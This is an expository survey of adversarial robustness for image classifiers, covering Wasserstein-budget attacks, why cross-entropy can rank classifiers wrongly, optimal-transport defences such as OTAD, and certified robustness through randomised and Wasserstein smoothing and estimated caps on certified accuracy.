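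Accuracy fell below AutoAttack's figures mainly because the budget was looser. When Le and colleagues limited each move to ε, choosing how to allocate the budget changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points, and AutoAttack remained the strongest attack on all three networks. The results therefore don't show that earlier tests under a per-input limit were wrong.

The comparison with W-PGD is fairer but still doesn't isolate the effect of allocation. The two-stage attack, using W-PGD to find candidates, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 46.7% to 31.4%. However, its candidates included results from attacks at 4ε and closer errors found by halving, while W-PGD on its own used only attacks at ε.

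The search designed by Le and colleagues gave the lowest accuracy under a W2 budget for each of 18 networks. On average, that accuracy was 4 to 7 points below the best alternative's, depending on the dataset. The true worst case could be lower still, since the linear programme optimises only over the candidates it is given.

### When cross-entropy ranks classifiers wrongly

Le and colleagues also prove that a lower worst-case surrogate loss guarantees a lower worst-case error for all datasets, budgets and classifiers only if the surrogate is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant for each class. Cross-entropy fails this condition because it varies with the classifier's confidence even when the answer is correct.

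The two rankings can disagree completely. With ten classes, suppose one classifier always gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and each other class slightly less than 0.10, so it is always right and has a cross-entropy of 2.21. Another classifier has a cross-entropy of only 0.71 but is always wrong, because it gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. If moving the inputs doesn't change these probabilities, an attacker can't alter either result. Le and colleagues prove a similar reversal for many common losses at every positive budget.

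The same mismatch can cause the inner search in adversarial training to choose a point the classifier gets right over one it gets wrong. Suppose the attacker can reach two points. At the first, the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. At the second, it gives the true class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55. The first point has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 compared with 0.80, but only the second is an error.

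This result differs from consistency, which concerns what happens as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. Far from that minimum, the surrogate risk can rank two classifiers in the wrong order even if minimising it would eventually find a good one. The theorem also doesn't show how often this happens with trained networks. In a comparison of one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the full test set, Le and colleagues point to one of the eight that had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy. They also produced reversals between 0% and 100% error, but each used a single image chosen for the purpose.

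### Building transport into the network

Some defences use optimal transport in the design of the classifier. Li, Min and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport Classifier*, compress each image to a short code before classifying it. For CIFAR-10, the code has 16 numbers instead of the image's 3,072. A second network reduces the W1 distance between the distribution of codes and a standard Gaussian.

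The theorem relates the transport cost between true labels and the classifier's outputs to the lowest loss achievable with codes of the required distribution. It concerns unaltered images, so it doesn't prove robustness. The evidence for that comes from attacks with full access to the model. Combined with adversarial training, the design reached 51.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, compared with 42.3% for adversarial training alone. PGD is a suitable test of this defence because it can follow gradients through both the encoder and the classifier, but a stronger attack might lower the figure.

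OTAD, the defence of Gai and colleagues, relies on the smoothness of optimal transport maps. Its first stage trains a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input. Penalising the total squared size of these corrections favours short paths from images to features, so the network approximates an optimal transport map. (In the experiments, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, played this role.)

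Yann Brenier proved that the optimal map for squared distance is the gradient of a convex function if the starting distribution has a density. OTAD's second stage uses this fact to replace the network's output on new images. It finds the nearest training images, usually ten, and fits a convex function whose gradient matches their features. The function's gradient at the new image becomes that image's feature, which a linear classifier uses to assign a class. A constant L in the fit limits how sharply the gradient can change.

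As long as the neighbours and the fitted function stay the same, moving the image by one unit changes its feature by at most L. But an attack can change which images are the nearest neighbours, and the algorithm raises L or drops neighbours when no function fits. Gai and colleagues don't bound how much the feature can change when this happens, or derive a distance within which the answer is certain to stay the same.

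They do prove a bound for a faster version, in which a transformer network imitates the fitting step. It limits how fast one attention layer's output can change with its input, but it can be very loose. With a single attention head, 21 input vectors of 2,048 numbers each, and a norm of 10 for the input and every weight matrix, the bound is about 124,000.

The claim of robustness therefore depends on tests. Since the fitting step has no ordinary gradient, Gai and colleagues adapted PGD by substituting the gradient of the original network, and also used attacks that need no gradients. On MNIST, with a Euclidean budget of 3, accuracy was 94.7% under the adapted PGD but 41.6% under Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. PGD with the substituted gradient evidently missed many errors.

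The problem is even clearer when the synthetic results of Gai and colleagues are compared with the lowest possible adversarial risk. Each class is a Gaussian whose mean lies at distance 1 from the origin, and all classes have the same covariance. With ε = 1, an attacker can shift every mean to the origin and make the classes identical. If the classes are equally common, no classifier can then be right more than half the time, and the limit is lower with more than two classes. Yet for the most concentrated classes, they report 100% accuracy under the adapted PGD at this budget, so the attack must have missed errors on at least half of the examples.

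On CIFAR-10, OTAD needs an additional network to choose good neighbours, because pixel distances are a poor guide. The best version classified 91.2% of clean images correctly and 86.1% under the adapted PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. When Gai and colleagues attacked the neighbour-choosing network instead, at the same budget, accuracy fell to 9.5%. With a different neighbour-choosing network, accuracy was 49.6% under the same attack, but only 60.6% on clean images.

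The faster version has gradients, so Gai and colleagues could test it with AutoAttack. It kept 76.3% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. Training the transformer to copy the original network's features instead of the fitted ones reduced its accuracy to 65.8%, so the fitting step seems to help against this attack. But the faster version chooses neighbours in the same way, and an attack on that choice would probably do far more damage. Gai and colleagues say the system is hard to attack if the neighbour-choosing network is secret, but an attacker in the evasion model knows the whole classifier.

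## Certified robustness and its limits

When an attack fails, either the classifier is robust or the attack was too weak, and the tests of OTAD showed how hard it can be to tell which. A certificate removes this doubt by proving that a classifier's answer on an input stays the same under every change within a stated budget. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the classifier is right and has a certificate. All other test inputs count towards its certified error.

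An attacker can't defeat a correct, certified answer, so the certified error is at least the adversarial risk. The adversarial risk of any classifier is at least R*. For the same data and budget, therefore,

certified error ≥ adversarial risk ≥ R*.

### Weak proofs, weak classifiers and unavoidable error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we have 1,000 test images and know all three quantities.

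| Quantity | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certified error | 400 | 40% |
| Adversarial risk | 250 | 25% |
| R* | 100 | 10% |

The classifier withstands every attack on 150 images, but we have no proof of this, so a better proof would help. Attacks cause errors on 250 other images. Better training could remove at most 150 of these errors, because even the best possible classifier would get 100 images wrong under attack, and better proofs can't change that.

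We rarely know the exact adversarial risk. If the certified error is 40% and the strongest available attack defeats the classifier on 220 of 1,000 images, the risk is between 22% and 40%. A better proof for this classifier could then lower the certified error by at most 18 points, and going below 22% would require a different classifier.

Proofs can be weak because exact ones take a lot of computation. An exact method decides whether a successful attack exists within the budget, while a conservative method either proves that none exists or gives no answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had yet worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Many conservative methods compute, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit could take.

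A tiny network shows how such a method can fail. Two units each copy the input x, and the score is 1 plus the first unit minus the second. The score is always 1, so no attack can change its sign. But if x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, so can each unit, and a method that treats the two ranges separately gives only a range of −1 to 3 for the score. Because that range includes negative scores, the method can't certify the answer.

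### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues turn any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g without analysing the network. For each input, g returns the class that f gives most often when we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Because g is defined over all possible noise, it always returns the same class for a given input, unlike a randomised classifier, which draws its answer at random.

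Suppose f outputs "A" on noisy copies of x with probability p, and let S be the unknown set of inputs on which f outputs "A". If the attacker moves x by δ, the distribution of noisy copies moves with it, and S may become less probable. To certify the output, we need to know how far the probability of S can fall.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best test for telling two distributions apart, answers this. At a point z, the density of the old cloud divided by that of the new one is

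exp( [‖δ‖² − 2δᵀ(z − x)] / 2σ² ).

The worst set S consists of the points where this ratio is highest. These points have the least new probability per unit of old probability, so swapping any part of S for points with a lower ratio would raise the probability after the attack. The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, so the worst S is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

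For S to have probability p before the attack, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud closer to it by ‖δ‖, so the probability of "A" is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

The probability of "A" stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is below the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attacker who moves the input by 0.3 can lower the probability of "A" to no less than about 75%, so the answer doesn't change.

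With more than two classes, we can also use an upper bound p_B on the probability of every other class. The radius becomes

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

If p_A is 0.9 and no other class has a probability above 0.02, the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.83, because the attacker has to raise a much less likely class to the same probability as "A".

Total variation (TV) also gives a certificate. No set can lose more probability than the TV between the two noise distributions, which is 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1. For p = 0.9, this certifies a radius of 1.05σ, compared with 1.28σ from the Neyman–Pearson bound, and it can never certify more than about 1.35σ, even for p close to 1. The TV bound is weaker because it must hold for sets of any initial probability, while the Neyman–Pearson bound only has to hold for sets with probability p.

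Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified from the class probabilities alone, because f might have the worst-case flat boundary. For such an f, the certificate is exact. For example, if two images of different classes are a distance Δ apart and a flat boundary lies halfway between them, smoothing certifies each image up to Δ/2 for any σ. The images also start to conflict at a budget of Δ/2. A neural network's boundary is rarely flat, so the smoothed classifier may be more robust than its certificate shows.

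The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. For an ImageNet photograph with 224 × 224 pixels and σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has a Euclidean length of about 194, while the certified radii are at most about 2. But the noise points in a random direction, so its component along any one attack has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The base classifier still has to recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues train it on images with the same level of noise.

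### Why the procedure abstains

We can't calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on random samples.

```
Input: base classifier f, input x, noise level σ, failure probability α
1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x. Let A be the most frequent answer.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the answers A.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit p for the probability of A
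   that is valid with confidence 1 - α.
4. If p > 1/2, output A and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.
```

The second batch has to be new because a class may lead in the first batch partly by luck. With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of outputting a wrong certificate for each image.

If "A" gets 60 out of 100 votes in the second batch, the lower limit for p is about 44%, so "A" may not be the majority answer and the procedure abstains. With 6,000 out of 10,000 votes, the lower limit is about 58.5%, and the procedure certifies a radius of 0.11 for σ = 0.5. More samples can therefore settle a close vote, but they can't break a tie between attacked classes.

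Predicting a class takes fewer samples than certifying a radius. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure abstained on 12% of unaltered images when it used 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. But an attacker can force frequent abstentions, without changing the smoothed classifier's true answer, by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where "A" may have only slightly more than half the votes. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which "A" keeps a clear lead.

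The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if the classifier answers "A" for all 100,000 noisy copies, the lower limit for p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would need about 24 million samples. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds with 100,000 samples, so 24 million would take over seven hours.

### Moving brightness within an image

In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Levine and Feizi (2019) certify classifiers against an attacker who moves brightness from pixel to pixel. They scale each image so that its pixel values add up to 1 and treat it as a distribution of mass over pixel positions. The attacker's budget limits the W1 distance between the original and altered images, so moving brightness to a neighbouring pixel uses less of the budget than moving the same amount across the image.

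Here a transport plan moves mass between the pixels of one image. In the transport between classes that determines R*, each point is a whole image and the mass is probability. The evasion model can combine the two by using the W1 distance between images as its distance d. The average of two images is halfway between them in this distance, so two images of different classes conflict when their W1 distance is at most twice the budget.

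Levine and Feizi describe a change to an image as brightness flowing between adjacent pixels. For example, a row of three pixels changes from 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 if we send 0.1 from the first to the second and 0.1 from the second to the third. The total flow is 0.2, the same as the W1 cost of moving 0.1 by two pixels. They prove that, for images, the smallest total flow that produces a change equals the W1 distance between the original and the changed image, with distance between pixels measured in horizontal plus vertical steps.

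They then smooth the classifier by adding random noise to every flow. The noise has a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero. If an attack changes the flows by a total of ρ, the probability of any answer changes by a factor of at most e^(√2ρ/σ). The top class can lose this factor and a rival can gain it. Converting to straight-line distances between pixels costs another factor of √2 in the radius, which gives

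ρ = (σ/4) · log[ p/(1 − p) ],

where p is again a lower limit for the probability of the top class. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 0.0115.

On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.0132, meaning that half of the images were classified correctly with a radius at least this large. An attacker with this budget can move 1.3% of an image's brightness by one pixel. Adding Laplace noise to the pixels instead of the flows gave a median of at most 0.0062. Noise on the flows does less harm because it cancels out inside any region of the image. In a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, noise on the pixels changes the total brightness with variance 100σ², while noise on the flows changes it only through flows across the patch's edge, with variance 40σ².

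The smoothed classifier withstood much larger attacks than it could certify. On MNIST, the median radius at which an attack succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius. This gap may be due to a weak proof, a weak attack, or both, and Levine and Feizi call for improving both the proofs and the attacks. Adversarial training did better than smoothing against large attacks but offered no guarantee.

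*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) tested this kind of smoothing on time series. The smoothing raised accuracy somewhat under small attacks but gave no reasonable defence at a W1 distance of about 0.06. On a line, only one set of flows turns one signal into another, so describing the attack by its flows loses no information. The poor result must therefore have another cause, such as the noise or the base classifier.

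### Certified accuracies by norm and budget

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives Euclidean certificates. For ℓ∞ budgets, designers often use certified training, which adjusts the network so that a conservative proof succeeds on as many training images as possible. Zhang and Sun (2024) report in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255 rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

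| Data | Budget | Certified accuracy | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 49% | 2019 | Cohen and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 37% | 2019 | Cohen and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 2 | 19% | 2019 | Cohen and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 12% | 2019 | Cohen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 62.8% | 2023 | Zhang and Sun |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 73.8% | 2024 | Zhang and Sun |
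| MNIST | W1 within the image, 0.0132 | 50% | 2019 | Levine and Feizi |
| CIFAR-10 | W1 within the image, 0.00022 | 50% | 2019 | Levine and Feizi |

These results are from 2019 to 2024, and later methods may have improved on them. The ImageNet figures come from 500 test images, so each has a standard error of about two points or less. They also come from three classifiers with different noise levels. Larger radii require more noise, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

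Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 2/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.43, so a Euclidean certificate with a larger radius also covers every ℓ∞ attack at 2/255.

### An estimated cap on certified accuracy

Zhang and Sun argue that much of the remaining certified error is unavoidable. They estimate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which is less than five percentage points above the 2023 record.

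1. Estimate the density of each class by spreading every image into a small cloud and adding up the clouds (kernel density estimation).
2. Smear the data by moving each input to a random point within its attack budget.
3. Find the Bayes classifier for the smeared data.
4. Count every smeared input within ε of this classifier's boundary as an error, and add the Bayes error of the rest.

Smearing mixes neighbouring inputs, so it cannot lower the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun measure the increase on Moons and Chan, two synthetic two-class datasets in the plane. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, the Bayes error rises from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan.

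These higher Bayes errors are lower bounds on R* for the same distribution, because random smearing is one of the attacks that the budget allows, but they are often much lower than R*. For two normal classes on a line with means −1 and 1, standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.5, the Bayes error is 15.9% without an attack and 16.8% after smearing. R* is 30.9%, because an attacker can move every input towards the other class.

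The fourth step is wrong because it counts the budget twice, requiring inputs that have already moved by up to ε to be another ε away from the boundary. Suppose one class is uniform from 0 to 1 and the other from 2.9 to 3.9, with ε = 0.9. A threshold at 1.95 classifies everything correctly under attack, so R* is zero and a certified accuracy of 100% is possible. After smearing, the first class extends up to 1.9 and the second down to 2.0, and about 18% of the smeared data lies within 0.9 of the other class's region. The four steps would therefore cap certified accuracy at 82%, which the threshold exceeds.

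The fourth step also measures the error of one particular classifier, and other classifiers can have lower error. For the earlier Gaussian classes, which share a mean and have standard deviations of 2 and 1, the four steps give a cap on certified accuracy below 30% at ε = 1, but a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of 50%.

On Moons, the estimated cap on accuracy is 85.72%, or an error of 14.28%, but only the 9.24% error from smearing is a proven lower limit. A network with certified training reached 84.24%, close to the cap, but this doesn't prove that no classifier could exceed it.

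### Where the overlap on CIFAR-10 comes from

Even without the problem in the fourth step, the cap on CIFAR-10 would depend on how we estimate overlap. The near-zero values of R* on image samples come from treating each image as a single point whose label is certain. At 2/255, such images almost never conflict across classes. Zhang and Sun replace the points with clouds, as Pydi and Jog did for their noisy limits, so the overlap depends on the clouds' width. For the same images, making the clouds a third as wide as in that earlier calculation lowers the Bayes error from 16% to 0.1% for two clouds at the average distance.

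Zhang and Sun also object that labels aren't certain. In CIFAR-10H, a relabelled version of CIFAR-10, people disagreed about more than a third of the images. This is a fair objection to an R* of exactly zero. If 90% of people see a cat in an image and 10% see a dog, and we take these shares as the label's probabilities, every classifier has an error of at least 10% on that image.

But uncertain labels explain only a small part of the cap. Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at between 3.1% and 5.2%. If no two images with different most likely labels conflict, a classifier can give each image's most likely label throughout its attack ball, and R* equals this Bayes error. R* for the images in the dataset would then be at most about 5%, while the cap implies 32.5%. Most of the difference must come from the estimated clouds and the extra margin around the boundary.

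Uncertain labels matter far more under a stricter definition of robustness used by Zhang and Sun, which also requires the classifier to match the labels of all nearby examples. On Moons, certified accuracy under this definition falls from 84.24% to practically zero as the number of examples grows, because some nearby example almost always has the other label. No such drop occurs under the usual definition, which considers only the attacked input's own label.

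Certificates can also give an upper bound on R* for the population, which a calculation on sample images can't. R* can't exceed a classifier's certified error on the population, and the certified error on new images estimates that figure. With 10,000 test images, the sampling margin at 95% confidence is 1.2 points. The 2023 record therefore puts R* for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 below about 38.4%, if the test images played no part in choosing the classifier. R* could be anywhere between this bound and the few per cent that comes from uncertain labels.

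### Tolerating some errors within the budget

Zhang and Sun (2024) study a weaker requirement in a second paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*. The classifier must be right on the original input, and at most a share κ of random points within the budget may get a different answer. They prove that the highest achievable accuracy never falls as κ grows and lies between the limits for strict robustness and for unaltered inputs.

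Two inputs can meet this requirement with different answers only if their attack balls share little volume. Every point in the shared part disagrees with at least one of the two answers, so the shared part can be at most 2κ of a ball. Under an ℓ∞ budget in n dimensions, the inputs must then differ by at least 2r in some coordinate, where

r = ε [ 1 − (2κ)^(1/n) ].

The requirement therefore separates classes only as much as strict robustness with budget r would. Zhang and Sun set κ = 0.1 in most experiments. In two dimensions r is then 0.55ε, but for a CIFAR-10 image it is only about 0.0005ε, so the cap on accuracy is close to the one for unaltered images.

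The best rule is voting, which gives each input the most common answer among the points within its budget. Zhang and Sun tested voting with 100 random points per input, on networks trained with three methods on four datasets. It raised accuracy under the weaker requirement in all twelve cases, by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, the best network reached 90.8% after voting, close to the estimated cap.

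This accuracy offers little protection against evasion, because an attacker doesn't choose points at random. Suppose a flat boundary cuts off a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image's attack ball, and the shortest way to cross it is to change all 3,072 values by equal amounts. The image meets the requirement for κ = 0.1. But in so many dimensions, nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to the parallel slice through its centre, so the boundary is only about 0.013ε away, just over 1% of the attacker's budget.
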